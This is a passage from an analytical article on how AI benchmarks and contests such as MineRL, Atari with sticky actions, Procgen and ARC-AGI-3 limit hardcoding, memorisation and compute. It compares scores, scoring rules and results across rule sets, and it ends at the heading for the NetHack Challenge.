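Guss and colleagues list as a limitation that the agent still received the ordinary Minecraft image, in which objects such as trees were recognisable. The organisers left the image unencoded to encourage research on learning from pixels. Entrants could therefore still write rules about what was on the screen, and one team did so in the 2021 track that allowed hardcoding. Its agent used hand-written colour filters to recognise certain blocks and avoid some ways of dying. In the restricted track, the written ban and the code review were meant to prevent this. The organisers also re-rendered the game for the final round, which put filters tuned to the original colours at a disadvantage.

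The rewards also remained in plain numbers, so teams could still use them to divide the task into stages. Mao and colleagues had chosen their stages by hand, but Lin and colleagues' program found them from the recordings. It made a separate stage wherever players took a long time to reach the next reward, and it merged neighbouring rewards that came in quick succession. This method needs no item names and could work in other games with a similar chain of rewards, but the decision to divide the task into stages suits Minecraft particularly well.

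Hierarchical methods were still common among the leading entries in 2020 and 2021, so if the organisers hoped that obfuscation would discourage them, it failed. But the autoencoder would make it fairly easy to follow Guss and colleagues' suggestion to train entries on a different task as well. The organisers could encode another game's actions and inventory into lists of the same length, and entries could train on them without changes to their code. The organisers did not try this in 2021, when AIcrowd's rules still restricted training to the encoded Minecraft environments.

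## Changing the environment and retraining entries from scratch

Encoding the actions makes it hard to write rules for playing a game, but people can still record a series of moves that works and play it back. A recording is of little use in Minecraft, which generates a new world for every episode. But in Atari games, which were the standard test of reinforcement learning for years, a recording could outscore learning methods.

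### Memorised moves and sticky actions

Researchers run these games through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that shows a program the screen of an Atari 2600 console and lets it press the buttons. The console had no source of randomness, so nearly every game starts in the same state, and the same button presses always lead to the same result. A program can therefore score well by memorising one good sequence of presses, without reacting to the screen.

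In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem of determinism by using the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit it. The Brute stores every sequence of moves it has tried in a tree, along with the rewards that followed. When a game has no randomness, trying a move once is enough to establish exactly where it leads. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier test, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

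Their remedy was sticky actions: at every time step, with probability 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the last one it executed. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a method that trains a neural network to play from the screen. Both had 50 million frames of practice under each condition.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
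|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five games before the change and in none afterwards. It lost more than 60 per cent of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11 per cent. The Brute's scores fell this much even though the version tested could estimate how likely each outcome of a move was.

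A short calculation shows why memorised sequences break down so fast. Suppose a sequence has *n* moves, each different from the one before. Each move has a 0.75 chance of taking effect on time, so the chance that the game executes the whole sequence exactly as planned is

P(*n*) = 0.75^*n*

This comes to 5.6 per cent for 10 moves, about 1 in 1.8 million for 50 and about 1 in 3 trillion for 100, halving roughly every 2.4 moves. Sticking makes no difference where a sequence repeats the same action, so the exponent is the number of times the action changes. A sequence that lasts 1,000 steps but changes action only 20 times has a 0.3 per cent chance of running exactly as planned, and one that holds down a single button is almost unaffected. The formula gives the chance of an exact repetition, but a sequence can still score well if a move comes one step late.

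The change hardly affects an agent that responds to what is on the screen. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the chance that the action takes effect exactly *k* steps late is 0.25^*k* × 0.75, so the average delay is a third of a step. At 60 frames per second, that is less than 6 milliseconds, and the agent can correct any error on the next frame.

Before 2017, researchers usually made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start. That changes the starting position but leaves the rest of the game predictable, and Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would break up memorised sequences too, but it would penalise good players. In *Q\*bert*, whose hero hops around a pyramid, one random hop can mean falling off the edge. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can switch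 to doing nothing, and the previous hop will probably not persist long enough to carry it over.

### The dispute over Go-Explore

Sticky actions did not settle whether an agent must also face randomness while it trains. In November 2018, Uber's AI laboratory announced that it had solved *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the agent must do many things right before it earns any reward. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes an algorithm with two phases. In the first, Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, loads the saved game at that point, makes random moves, and adds any new situations to the archive. This phase uses no neural network and produces long recordings of successful play, which fail if anything is even slightly different when they are replayed.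 In the second phase, a network learns from the recordings while the game adds random delays at the start, so that the agent learns to cope with them.

The agent averaged 35,410 points, compared with 11,347 for the previous best method. When the researchers used their own knowledge of what matters in the game to add the hero's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held to the archive, the average rose to 469,209, about 13 times as high.

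One of two main objections the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan raised to the evaluation in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* (2018) was that Uber had tested with random delays at the start, while the previous record was set with sticky actions. Irpan thought repeating the second phase with sticky actions would easily fix this, and the team did so within weeks. The average score without the extra information barely changed, at 33,836, while the average with it fell by 40 per cent to 281,264. Both were still far above the previous record.

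Irpan cared more about the training. Go-Explore could load any saved game, which competing methods did not do. It also relied on the assumption that a solution found without randomness is a good starting point for one that works with randomness. Irpan imagined an archer who can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny one is the better choice, so a recording made in still air would teach the archer to attempt a shot that no one can make reliably in a strong wind.

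Lehman and colleagues replied that whether training must include randomness depends on what the game represents. If engineers have a simulator and want a robot that works reliably at the end, it does not matter whether training involved randomness. But a robot that must learn in the real world, where nobody can reload a saved position, needs a training method that handles randomness from the start. Lehman and colleagues proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases and acknowledged that they had not yet tested Go-Explore on the second.

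*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) later described a version of the method that gives up saved games and predictable training. It instead trains a network to find its way back to earlier situations. This version averaged 97,728 points, about one-eighteenth of the 1,731,645 averaged by an improved version of the original method, which still loaded saved games. Both used the extra information about rooms and keys, which small hand-written programs extracted from the screen. The new version still scored eight times as much as the best competing method, but the hand-written programs may account for part of that lead. As Irpan had predicted, requiring randomness throughout training led to a different kind of algorithm.

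### Training in the organisers' hands

Uber's researchers could choose their own training conditions. In the second round of the MineRL contests, the organisers took over the training themselves.

In the first round in 2019, teams trained their own agents and could submit up to 25 of them. The 13 top-scoring teams that complied with the rules went on to the second round, where each could submit up to five training programs but no trained agents. As Milani and colleagues describe, the organisers deleted large files, started each network from random weights and trained it for up to six days. Each program could take 8 million steps, about 110 hours of play, on a machine with no outside connection.

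A network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, typically take up four bytes each. A 4-megabyte file, the largest allowed in 2019, could therefore hold about a million weights, and a file at the later 30-megabyte limit could hold more than seven million. These limits kept out most large image-processing networks, but a team could still have hidden a small trained network for a simple job such as crafting, so the organisers also needed the written ban and the code review.

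The organisers also trained and tested the entries in an altered version of Minecraft, with surface textures that no team had seen and a different set of actions. Teams had received other replacement textures to check whether their programs coped with such a change. In 2020, according to Guss and colleagues, the organisers also altered what the actions did and some of the game's mechanics, and converted the human recordings to match. Colour filters and lists of action codes from the first round were therefore of little use.

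The agents trained in the altered game before the organisers scored them there. The second round therefore tested whether the training program could adapt to a new version of Minecraft, not whether a finished agent could handle changes it had not trained on. A general learning method should adapt, since it trains on the new textures throughout. But teams could still use knowledge that holds in any version of Minecraft. For example, players need wood before stone, so teams could divide the task into stages in that order.

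### What the 2019 rankings show

Of the nine leading teams in the first round of 2019, these six also appear among the top nine in the second:

| Team | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| CraftRL | 33.15 (4th) | 23.81 (4th) |
| CDS | 29.62 (5th) | 61.61 (1st) |
| mc_rl | 27.43 (6th) | 42.41 (2nd) |
| I4DS | 23.96 (7th) | 40.80 (3rd) |
| UEFDRL | 21.70 (8th) | 17.90 (5th) |
| TD240 | 17.12 (9th) | 15.19 (6th) |

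The winner had come fifth in the first round, and the first round's top three, MeatMountain, xt and shadowyzy, are missing from the second round's results. Milani and colleagues give no reason for their absence. The teams may have broken a rule, dropped out or scored below ninth place. The scores therefore don't establish that retraining exposed overfitting, meaning that the early leaders had tuned their entries to details of the original game.

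The six remaining teams finished in the same order as before, except that CraftRL fell behind three teams it had previously beaten. Their average score rose from 25.5 to 33.6, whereas widespread overfitting should have lowered it. But the teams had kept working on their entries between the rounds, with $1,500 each in computing credits, so better programs could have raised the scores and hidden some overfitting.

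Chance also affects the scores. A single episode that reaches the iron pickaxe raises a 100-episode average by more than five points, which exceeds several of the gaps in the table. Measuring overfitting would have required training the same program several times in both the original and the altered game, and the organisers published no such comparison.

The 2020 results are no easier to interpret. The winner, which was later disqualified, had placed fifth in the first round with only 6.40 points. Before the second round, it switched from a track that allowed only imitation learning to one that also allowed reinforcement learning, so its rise is not reliable evidence of the effect of retraining.

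### Procgen's hidden games

A second contest in 2020 came closer to the missing comparison. It used Procgen, a collection of 16 simple video games that generate new levels at random. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the collection, suggests that overfitting may be common on older benchmarks such as Atari, where agents are trained and tested in the same environments. In Procgen, researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on another.

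For the contest, the organisers made four more games that entrants never saw. Teams submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it separately on each game, for 8 million steps and at most two hours on one graphics processor (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*). They then tested each agent on 1,000 random levels. A score of 0 is roughly the worst possible result in a game, and 1 is roughly the best.

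In the final, the organisers evaluated ten teams on all 20 games in two tracks. Agents could practise on unlimited levels in one track and on only 200 levels per game in the other. All ten teams scored lower with 200 levels, and their average fell from 0.69 to 0.48. TRI, which won both tracks, dropped from 0.77 to 0.61. The ranking also changed. The team MSRL was seventh with unlimited levels and second with 200, while the entrant Joao Schapke went from second to eighth. The comparison is imperfect because teams could submit different programs to the two tracks, but the games and the training budget were the same. It is much better evidence than the MineRL rankings that doing well on familiar material and doing well on new material are different abilities.

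The hidden games also let the organisers do without some of MineRL's prohibitions. TRI subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever its agent did nothing, which MineRL's rules would probably have banned as reward shaping. In Procgen, a hand-made reward had to help across 20 games, four of them hidden, so a trick that worked in only one game added little to the score. The organisers weakened this protection in the final by weighting all games equally, which reduced the hidden games' share of the score to a fifth, from half in the first two main rounds.

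Mohanty and colleagues see the variety of games as the main difference from MineRL, which changed the appearance and controls of one game but kept the same task. A team cannot hand-code the stages of a game it has never heard of.

### New levels for finished agents

Some contests changed only the levels and left the training to the entrants. In the Obstacle Tower Challenge of 2019, agents climbed a tower of up to 100 floors, whose rooms and puzzles varied between towers. Entrants submitted finished agents, which then played in towers they had not seen. In early tests reported in *Obstacle Tower* (2019), an agent trained with a standard method coped with new conditions much worse than even the weakest human player.

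The winning entry nevertheless reached floor 19.4 on average and the runner-up floor 16, while people averaged about 15. *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020), which reports these figures, says that several approaches simplified the problem in similar ways and that many of these simplifications were probably unnecessary. Because the organisers did not retrain the entries, the scores cannot show how much the winners owed to such simplifications, to extra computing power or to a better learning method.

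The ViZDoom competitions of 2016 and 2017 had a similar design. Bots fought one another in the shooting game *Doom*, sometimes on maps their developers had not seen. Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018), in *ViZDoom Competitions*, explain that bots in commercial shooting games usually cheat by reading the positions of objects and opponents from the game's memory. The contest bots received only the image on the screen. The ViZDoom software can also label every object and draw a map, but the organisers turned these aids off for the matches. Reinforcement learning produced capable bots, but none could compete successfully with people.

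New levels are effective against memorisation, because a route through one tower is no use in the next, but much less effective against hardcoding. A rule such as "if an enemy is in the centre of the screen, shoot" works on any map. To catch such rules, organisers have to change the game itself, or inspect or rerun the code that produced the agent.

### The cost of retraining

In 2019, retraining five programs from each of 13 teams could have taken up to 390 machine-days. The organisers could promise to retrain everything only because they had fixed the number of finalists, the hardware and the training time in advance. Milani and colleagues report that the fixed training time also delayed the results. Each program had to run for a set period on a specific type of machine, so the organisers could not speed up training by using faster hardware or splitting the work. They had also postponed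 the submission deadline, which left less time for retraining before the scheduled announcement. They kept the fixed hardware and training time because these made results reproducible and rewarded methods that learned from little practice.

Procgen was easier to schedule because each training run took at most two hours and the organisers could carry out many at once. A finalist in both tracks still needed 120 runs (three for each of 20 games in each track), or up to 240 hours on a graphics processor. Over the whole contest, the organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions and produced more than 172,000 saved versions of trained agents. Of the 545 people who registered, only 18, in 10 teams, reached the final.

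### Models that nobody can retrain

MineRL's organisers limited training in 2020 to four days on a single graphics processor because that was the most they could expect from someone with consumer hardware. Training a leading language model takes many thousands of more powerful processors running for weeks or months, and no contest could repeat that for each entry. Contest organisers would also need the training code and data, but the leading companies treat these as trade secrets and normally give organisers access only to the finished model, through the company's interface.

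Even an organiser with unlimited money who retrained a language model from scratch would have a problem with the training data. A MineRL network started without knowledge of Minecraft, but a language model learns from much of the public web, including guides to Minecraft, NetHack and most other popular games. Retraining it on the same text would give it the same knowledge, and removing every relevant page would produce a different model from the one people use.

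Recent benchmarks therefore leave the model as it is and change the task. Versions 2 (2025) and 3 (2026) of ARC use purpose-made puzzles and games, some of which the organisers keep private. A MineRL entry had 8 million steps to learn before scoring began, whereas in version 3 of ARC the model learns the rules during the test, and every move it makes while learning counts towards the score.

Organisers can test a finished model on new games without knowing how its developer trained it, but they lose the control over prior practice that retraining provided. A developer can invent hundreds of similar games and train a model on them before the test. MineRL's organisers could rule out such preparation by starting the network from random weights. With a finished model, organisers can only try to make the new games different enough that practice on the developer's games does not help much.

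## Limits on compute, training samples and moves

In 2021, MineRL's organisers limited each program's training to 8 million steps and four days on one Nvidia K80, a graphics processor that was already about seven years old. Organisers who test finished language models can instead limit what a system uses during the test. Every such limit leaves something uncounted, which gives entrants a reason to put their effort there.

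| Limit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MineRL: 8 million steps, four days on one machine | Practice and computing in the final training run | Earlier runs in which a team tuned its program |
| ARC competition on Kaggle: fixed hardware, limited time, no internet | Computing during the test | Training before the test |
| ARC's verified leaderboard: $10,000 per run | Money spent during the test | Training before the test |
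| ARC-AGI-3: five times the human number of moves | Moves in the game | Reasoning between moves |

### Eight million steps of Minecraft

A full MineRL episode lasts 18,000 steps, so 8 million steps come to about 444 episodes, which Kanervisto and colleagues round to 450. An agent needs to craft a wooden pickaxe only once per episode. Even an agent that succeeded every time would therefore see about 450 examples of the right action in 8 million steps, and an agent early in training would see far fewer.

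The problem gets worse further along the route to the diamond. Suppose an agent has an even chance of obtaining each of the 12 items once it has the one before. It then reaches the diamond in one episode out of 4,096 on average. It has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding even one diamond in its whole training run, so it can hardly learn from the reward for finding one.

A hand-written crafting rule works in the first episode, whereas a learning agent might match it after billions of steps. The fewer training steps the organisers allow, the bigger the rule's advantage, so limiting steps without also restricting hand-written knowledge will probably reward that knowledge.

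Teams can also use knowledge from permitted sources. The team SneakySquids, which finished third in the restricted track in 2021, started with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. The team found that GPT-2 learned Minecraft faster and scored higher than similar networks that started from random weights. The text used to train GPT-2 did not count towards the 8 million steps.

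The limit forced other teams to divide their training budget. The fourth-placed team, which had cut the human recordings into equal slices, found that longer slices produced better sub-policies but left less of the budget for the controller that chose among them. The team blamed this for its modest result.

The organisers did not limit how many experiments a team could run before submitting. Kanervisto and colleagues note that one copy of the game runs at no more than 300 steps per second, so 8 million steps take at least seven and a half hours. Comparing 50 settings of a learning algorithm would take more than two weeks on one copy, but a team with 50 machines could do it overnight. The sample limit therefore tested how well the final program learned from few samples, without counting the samples the team used to design it.

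Kanervisto and colleagues suspect that the restricted track's limit on training frames was too strict for high scores. They point to the 2021 open-track entry that found diamonds. It used hand-designed actions and trained on 2.5 billion frames, over 300 times the limit.

### Minecraft without the limits

Researchers outside the contest later obtained diamonds with learned agents, using very different amounts of data and practice.

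| System | Human recordings | Practice in the game | Controls and rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (2022) | About 2,000 hours with key presses, 70,000 hours of online video | About 16.8 billion frames | Ordinary mouse and keyboard | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes |
| DreamerV3 (*Nature*, 2025) | None | 100 million steps | One-command crafting, faster block breaking | Every trained agent found a diamond at least once |
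| Dreamer 4 (2025) | About 2,500 hours with key presses | None | Ordinary mouse and keyboard | Diamond in 0.7% of one-hour episodes |

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI built VPT and described it in *Video PreTraining*. They paid people to play Minecraft while software recorded their key presses, and used the recordings to train a network to infer key presses from video. This network labelled 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and a second network learned to imitate the players in them. The second network then practised by trial and error, with rewards for obtaining items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so VPT went beyond the MineRL task, but it practised for about 2,100 times as many frames as a MineRL entry could.

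DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues, used no human recordings. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and improves its policy largely by practising on these predictions. This lets it learn much more from each real step. It used 100 million steps, only 12.5 times MineRL's limit.

Hafner and colleagues made the task easier by making blocks break faster, because an agent new to the game acts partly at random and seldom holds the attack button long enough to break one. This change drew on the researchers' knowledge of where new agents get stuck, although the agent still had to discover the whole route to the diamond. MineRL entrants were not allowed to change the game.

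Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 on about 180 million frames from the recordings that OpenAI had paid for, and let it practise inside its own world model but never in the real game. It would technically satisfy any limit on steps in the game, even zero. But it learned from about three times as many recorded frames as MineRL supplied and used far more computing power than one K80 could provide in four days, so a limit on steps alone would be a poor measure of what such a system needed.

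These systems differ in too many ways to show how much human knowledge a given number of steps can replace. Their results still show that agents can learn despite the pickaxe's rarity, and that eight million steps was a demanding limit for the methods of 2021.

### Offline notebooks

ARC's annual competition limits computing during the test. Entrants submit a notebook, a program that Kaggle runs on its own machines. For 2026, ARC Prize lists four hardware options: no graphics processor, two Nvidia T4s, one P100, or an RTX 6000 reserved for ARC-AGI-3. Sessions with a graphics processor have no internet connection, so entrants cannot call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude.

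The hardware limits the size of the model. At one byte per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 27 gigabytes, which is too large for a P100's 16 gigabytes of memory but fits in an RTX 6000's 96. ARC Prize reports that the top three entries in the competition's first interim prize round, which ended in June 2026, ran open models with 27 billion or 31 billion weights.

Larger models fit but run slowly. ARC Prize supplies a sample notebook for a model with 120 billion weights and advises entrants to call the model only when they need its reasoning. The notebook's suggested settings limit each game to 50 moves and show the model only the last two steps. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of one public game alone, so a time limit can act as a much tighter limit on moves. If an entrant allows too much time for each game, the whole run fails.

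These limits also make human knowledge more attractive, because simple rules take almost no computing power. The second-place entry in June chose its exploratory clicks with hardcoded rules that favoured small, button-like shapes in rare colours and needed no graphics processor. But the winning team, Tufa Labs, found that its model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised.

AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network, is a more extreme case. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* as a test of how far symbolic methods can go. It searches for a short program that explains each puzzle, guided by hand-built pattern-matchers for ideas from Core Knowledge. It solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a computing cost of $0.000035 each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the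 winner of the 2025 competition solved 24.03 per cent of a private set for $0.20 each. The two scores come from different puzzles, but the winner's cost per puzzle was more than 5,000 times higher. AlexNot's figure excludes the work people did in advance to decide what kinds of pattern it should look for.

The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, also benefited from preparation that the run limit did not count, having trained its small model on many artificial puzzles before the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the best offline entries had scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A strict run limit no longer prevents high scores on these benchmarks.

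### The $10,000 ceiling and o3

Commercial models cannot enter the Kaggle competition, so ARC Prize tests them separately. In 2024 it announced in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that it would keep two rankings, one with Kaggle's limits and one that allowed internet access and limited only cost.

The second ranking became famous that December, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on version 1. With six attempts at each puzzle, at about $20 a puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 per cent and stayed within the $10,000 limit. With 1,024 attempts, it used about 172 times as much computing power and scored 87.5 per cent. That was above the 85 per cent required for the competition's grand prize, but o3 did not run offline and was not open source, and the second run was far over the cost limit.

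Extra computing power alone roughly halved the share of ARC puzzles that o3 left unsolved, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. A reader who saw only the higher score could not have known how much the extra computing power contributed. The lower score also relied on resources that were not counted, because OpenAI had included most of ARC's public training puzzles in o3's training data.

Costs then fell quickly. In ARC Prize's December 2025 test, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at $11.64 a puzzle, against an estimated $4,500 for o3's higher score. Leading models have now largely solved version 1, but systems that have to learn from very little data have not. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, reports training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics processor. Vakde considers the benchmark still open as a test of data efficiency, if one excludes language models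 and methods that rely on large amounts of artificial data or built-in human knowledge.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* caps each run at $10,000 but does not limit the money or computing power spent on earlier training. Outside developers who want ARC Prize to verify their entries must supply a notebook that finishes within 12 hours, although the notebook may run heavy computation on rented machines elsewhere.

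The foundation calculates costs from the prices that companies charge the public. A company could therefore lower a model's measured cost by cutting its price, without making the model more efficient.

ARC Prize has not kept to the ceiling for the strongest models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 12 runs that cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. ARC Prize warns in its policy that some verified results may not meet the policy's criteria, but with exceptions this large, the ceiling is a weak guide to what the leaderboard contains. Even the cheapest run cost about $315 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

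More reasoning sometimes made a run cheaper. Under the same test conditions, Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning switched off and $26,098 at the highest setting, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it quickly, while one that doesn't keeps making paid requests. A strict cost limit could therefore stop a run at a weaker setting before one at a stronger setting.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores moves

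RHAE, the ARC-AGI-3 score, stands for Relative Human Action Efficiency. It gives each completed level the score

*S* = min{1.15, (*h* / *a*)²}

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of moves the agent made. If a person needs 10 moves, an agent that also needs 10 scores 100 per cent, one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. A level the agent does not complete scores zero.

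The sources give different maximum scores for a level. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115 per cent, but its formula squares the 1.15, which would allow 132 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits a level's score to 1.15, and the software's change history in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* records a rise in the cap from 100 to 115 per cent. The cap in use therefore appears to be 115 per cent, which an agent reaches with about 7 per cent fewer moves than the baseline.

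Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human moves | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 160 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

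The last column adds up to 4.15. Dividing that by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 27.7 per cent, although the agent completed four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finished only the first four levels here could score at most 10/15, or 66.7 per cent, however few moves it used. Without this cap, an agent that scored 115 per cent on each of those four levels would get 76.7 per cent.

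In April 2026, ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old maximum, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still miss a perfect score. Now an agent that earns 115 per cent on the first four levels of a five-level game needs only 70 per cent on the last for a perfect score, so it can use about 20 per cent more moves there than the baseline.

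The foundation also changed the baseline from the second-best human to the median human. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest route, so the old baseline partly measured luck. The two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

### Who counts as the human baseline

The median covers only testers who completed the level. If four of ten testers finish, the third-best of the four sets the baseline, and the six who failed have no effect on it.

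In the figures ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, testers solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42 per cent. In one game, only 2 of 14 players got to the end. People can solve each game, as the foundation emphasises, but a typical tester would score well below 100 per cent on the full set.

In a forum post, momom2 argues that this choice of baseline guarantees high human scores, that squaring penalises anything below them, and that the caps hide superhuman play. According to momom2, the result is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches the best humans. The objection to the baseline is sound, since "human level" here means the level of people who succeeded. The yes-or-no description is too strong, because an agent that needs 50 per cent more moves than the baseline still earns 44 per cent. The caps do hide superhuman play, so readers also need the move counts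 to see it.

### What the move limit does to brute force

Suppose a level has four keys and only one sequence of six presses wins. An agent that tried the 4,096 possible sequences in random order would need about 12,000 moves on average. If a person needs 10 moves, the agent would score less than 0.0001 per cent. A person who works out what each key does can find the sequence after a few experiments.

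In its official tests, the ARC Prize foundation would stop the agent before that point, because it limits agents to five times the human number of moves, or 50 in this case. The agent could try eight full sequences, with a 0.2 per cent chance that one of them is right.

The foundation introduced the cut-off to save money, since testing one leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, which is correct for a single level, because a level completed at exactly five times the baseline earns 4 per cent and a slower one would earn even less. But an agent must finish each level before it can start the next. An agent that needed six times the human number of moves on level 2 to understand the game could also miss all the later levels, where it might have played well.

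The level weights reduce the effect of luck on the score. The foundation generally rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, but it accepts some lucky wins on the introductory levels. On the first level of one public game, random play wins once in 355 attempts. In a five-level game, the first level contributes only a fifteenth of the score.

An agent could also get round the limit by exploring a game at length, then starting again and submitting a short solution. But the competition mode in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit*, which all Kaggle entries must use, lets an agent open each game only once. The agent can restart a level but not the whole game, and it cannot check its score along the way.

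Searching for a winning sequence worked better before the scoring became this strict. In a preview contest in 2025, both leading entries tried as many actions as possible, hoping to find a winning combination. The winner trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58 per cent on hidden games. ARC Prize added squaring and level weights to the scoring in March 2026. Without squaring, an agent that needed twice as many moves as a person would have earned half the points.

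RHAE penalises brute force only when it uses moves in the game. Reasoning and running code between moves do not count, so an agent that has worked out the rules can test thousands of plans in its own simulation and then carry out the best one. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote search programs for individual games. Leaving this computation uncounted is consistent with Chollet's definition of intelligence, which concerns how much experience a system needs, but a high RHAE score does not show how much computing power the agent used.

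### Failing or playing like a person

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI would need many more moves than people to explore a game, so the number of moves would keep separating the two even in games both could finish. It now reports that brute-force methods still need many more moves, but that leading models show a "more binary-like pattern". Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. In one run, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many.

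Differences in RHAE between these models therefore depend mainly on how many levels each one works out. Counting completed levels would probably rank them in about the same order. The move count still matters for distinguishing them from a search program that reaches the same level by trying everything.

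## What happened when hand-written bots were allowed

In 2021, two contests let entrants hand-code as much of their own knowledge as they liked. One was the open track of the MineRL contest, which ran alongside the restricted track on the same diamond task. The other was the NetHack Challenge, whose organisers did not limit how teams built or trained their agents. They give some idea of what a ban on hardcoding removes.

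### One Minecraft task under two rulebooks

The best entry in MineRL's open track scored 645.55, more than eight times the 76.97 that won the restricted track. Six teams reached the top ten in both tracks:

| Team | Open track | Restricted track |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 76.97 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 8.84 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 (first round) |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 (first round) |
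| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 (first round) |

All six scored higher in the open track, by factors ranging from 1.3 to 40. PA-P scored lower without the restrictions than X3 did with them, so being allowed to write rules did not guarantee a good result.

The winning open entry was a learned agent. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, the team WinOrGoHome replaced the game's controls with 20 hand-designed actions and used its understanding of Minecraft to switch some of them off at times. It also gave the network a running count of the items collected, and designed extra rewards around which items are needed to obtain others. The agent found a diamond in 21 of its 100 scored episodes. Those diamonds account for about 215 of its points. The remaining 430 mean that it earned, on average, almost four-fifths of the points available before the diamond.

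The runner-up, X3, came closer to a symbolic bot. Its agent followed a behaviour tree, a branching set of hand-written rules that choose the next action based on the situation. One part of the tree made the agent keep attacking until the inventory changed or time ran out. The rules handled every stage except chopping down trees, for which the team trained a network. According to X3, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 per cent of runs and found a diamond in 10 per cent. Those rates would give an average of at least 485 points, so they probably come from different runs than the official score of 442.38.

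X3's division of labour makes sense because an agent has to find a tree in the image and walk up to it before it can chop, which is much harder to write rules for than crafting. Kanervisto and colleagues report that reinforcement learning worked better for this part.

### What else changed along with the ban

The two tracks differed in much more than hardcoding:

| | Open track | Restricted track |
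|---|---|---|
| Hand-written behaviour, rewards and actions | Allowed | Banned |
| Inventory and commands | Readable | Encoded as numbers |
| Training | Any amount, on any hardware | 8 million steps in four days on one K80 |
| What the organisers scored | The team's finished agent | An agent they had trained themselves |
| Final test | New worlds | New worlds with altered game mechanics |

WinOrGoHome's open entry scored 28 times as high as the same team's restricted entry. It used hand-designed actions and rewards, and it also trained on more frames, 2.5 billion in total. The team did not publish a version with only one of these changes, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

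X3's two scores are better evidence about hardcoding. A behaviour tree needs no training, so the amount of training could have directly affected only the tree-chopping part of X3's open entry. X3 also won the restricted track, so its low score there doesn't reflect a weak team, yet its open score was almost six times as high. Readable inputs explain some of the gap, but encoding the inputs in the restricted track served the same purpose as the ban on hardcoding.

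The organisers also counted how often agents obtained each item. In the restricted track, the leading agents' success rates dropped sharply at the wooden pickaxe, the first tool they had to craft. The winner of the open track had no such drop. This suggests that human knowledge helped most at the rare crafting steps.

### The NetHack Challenge

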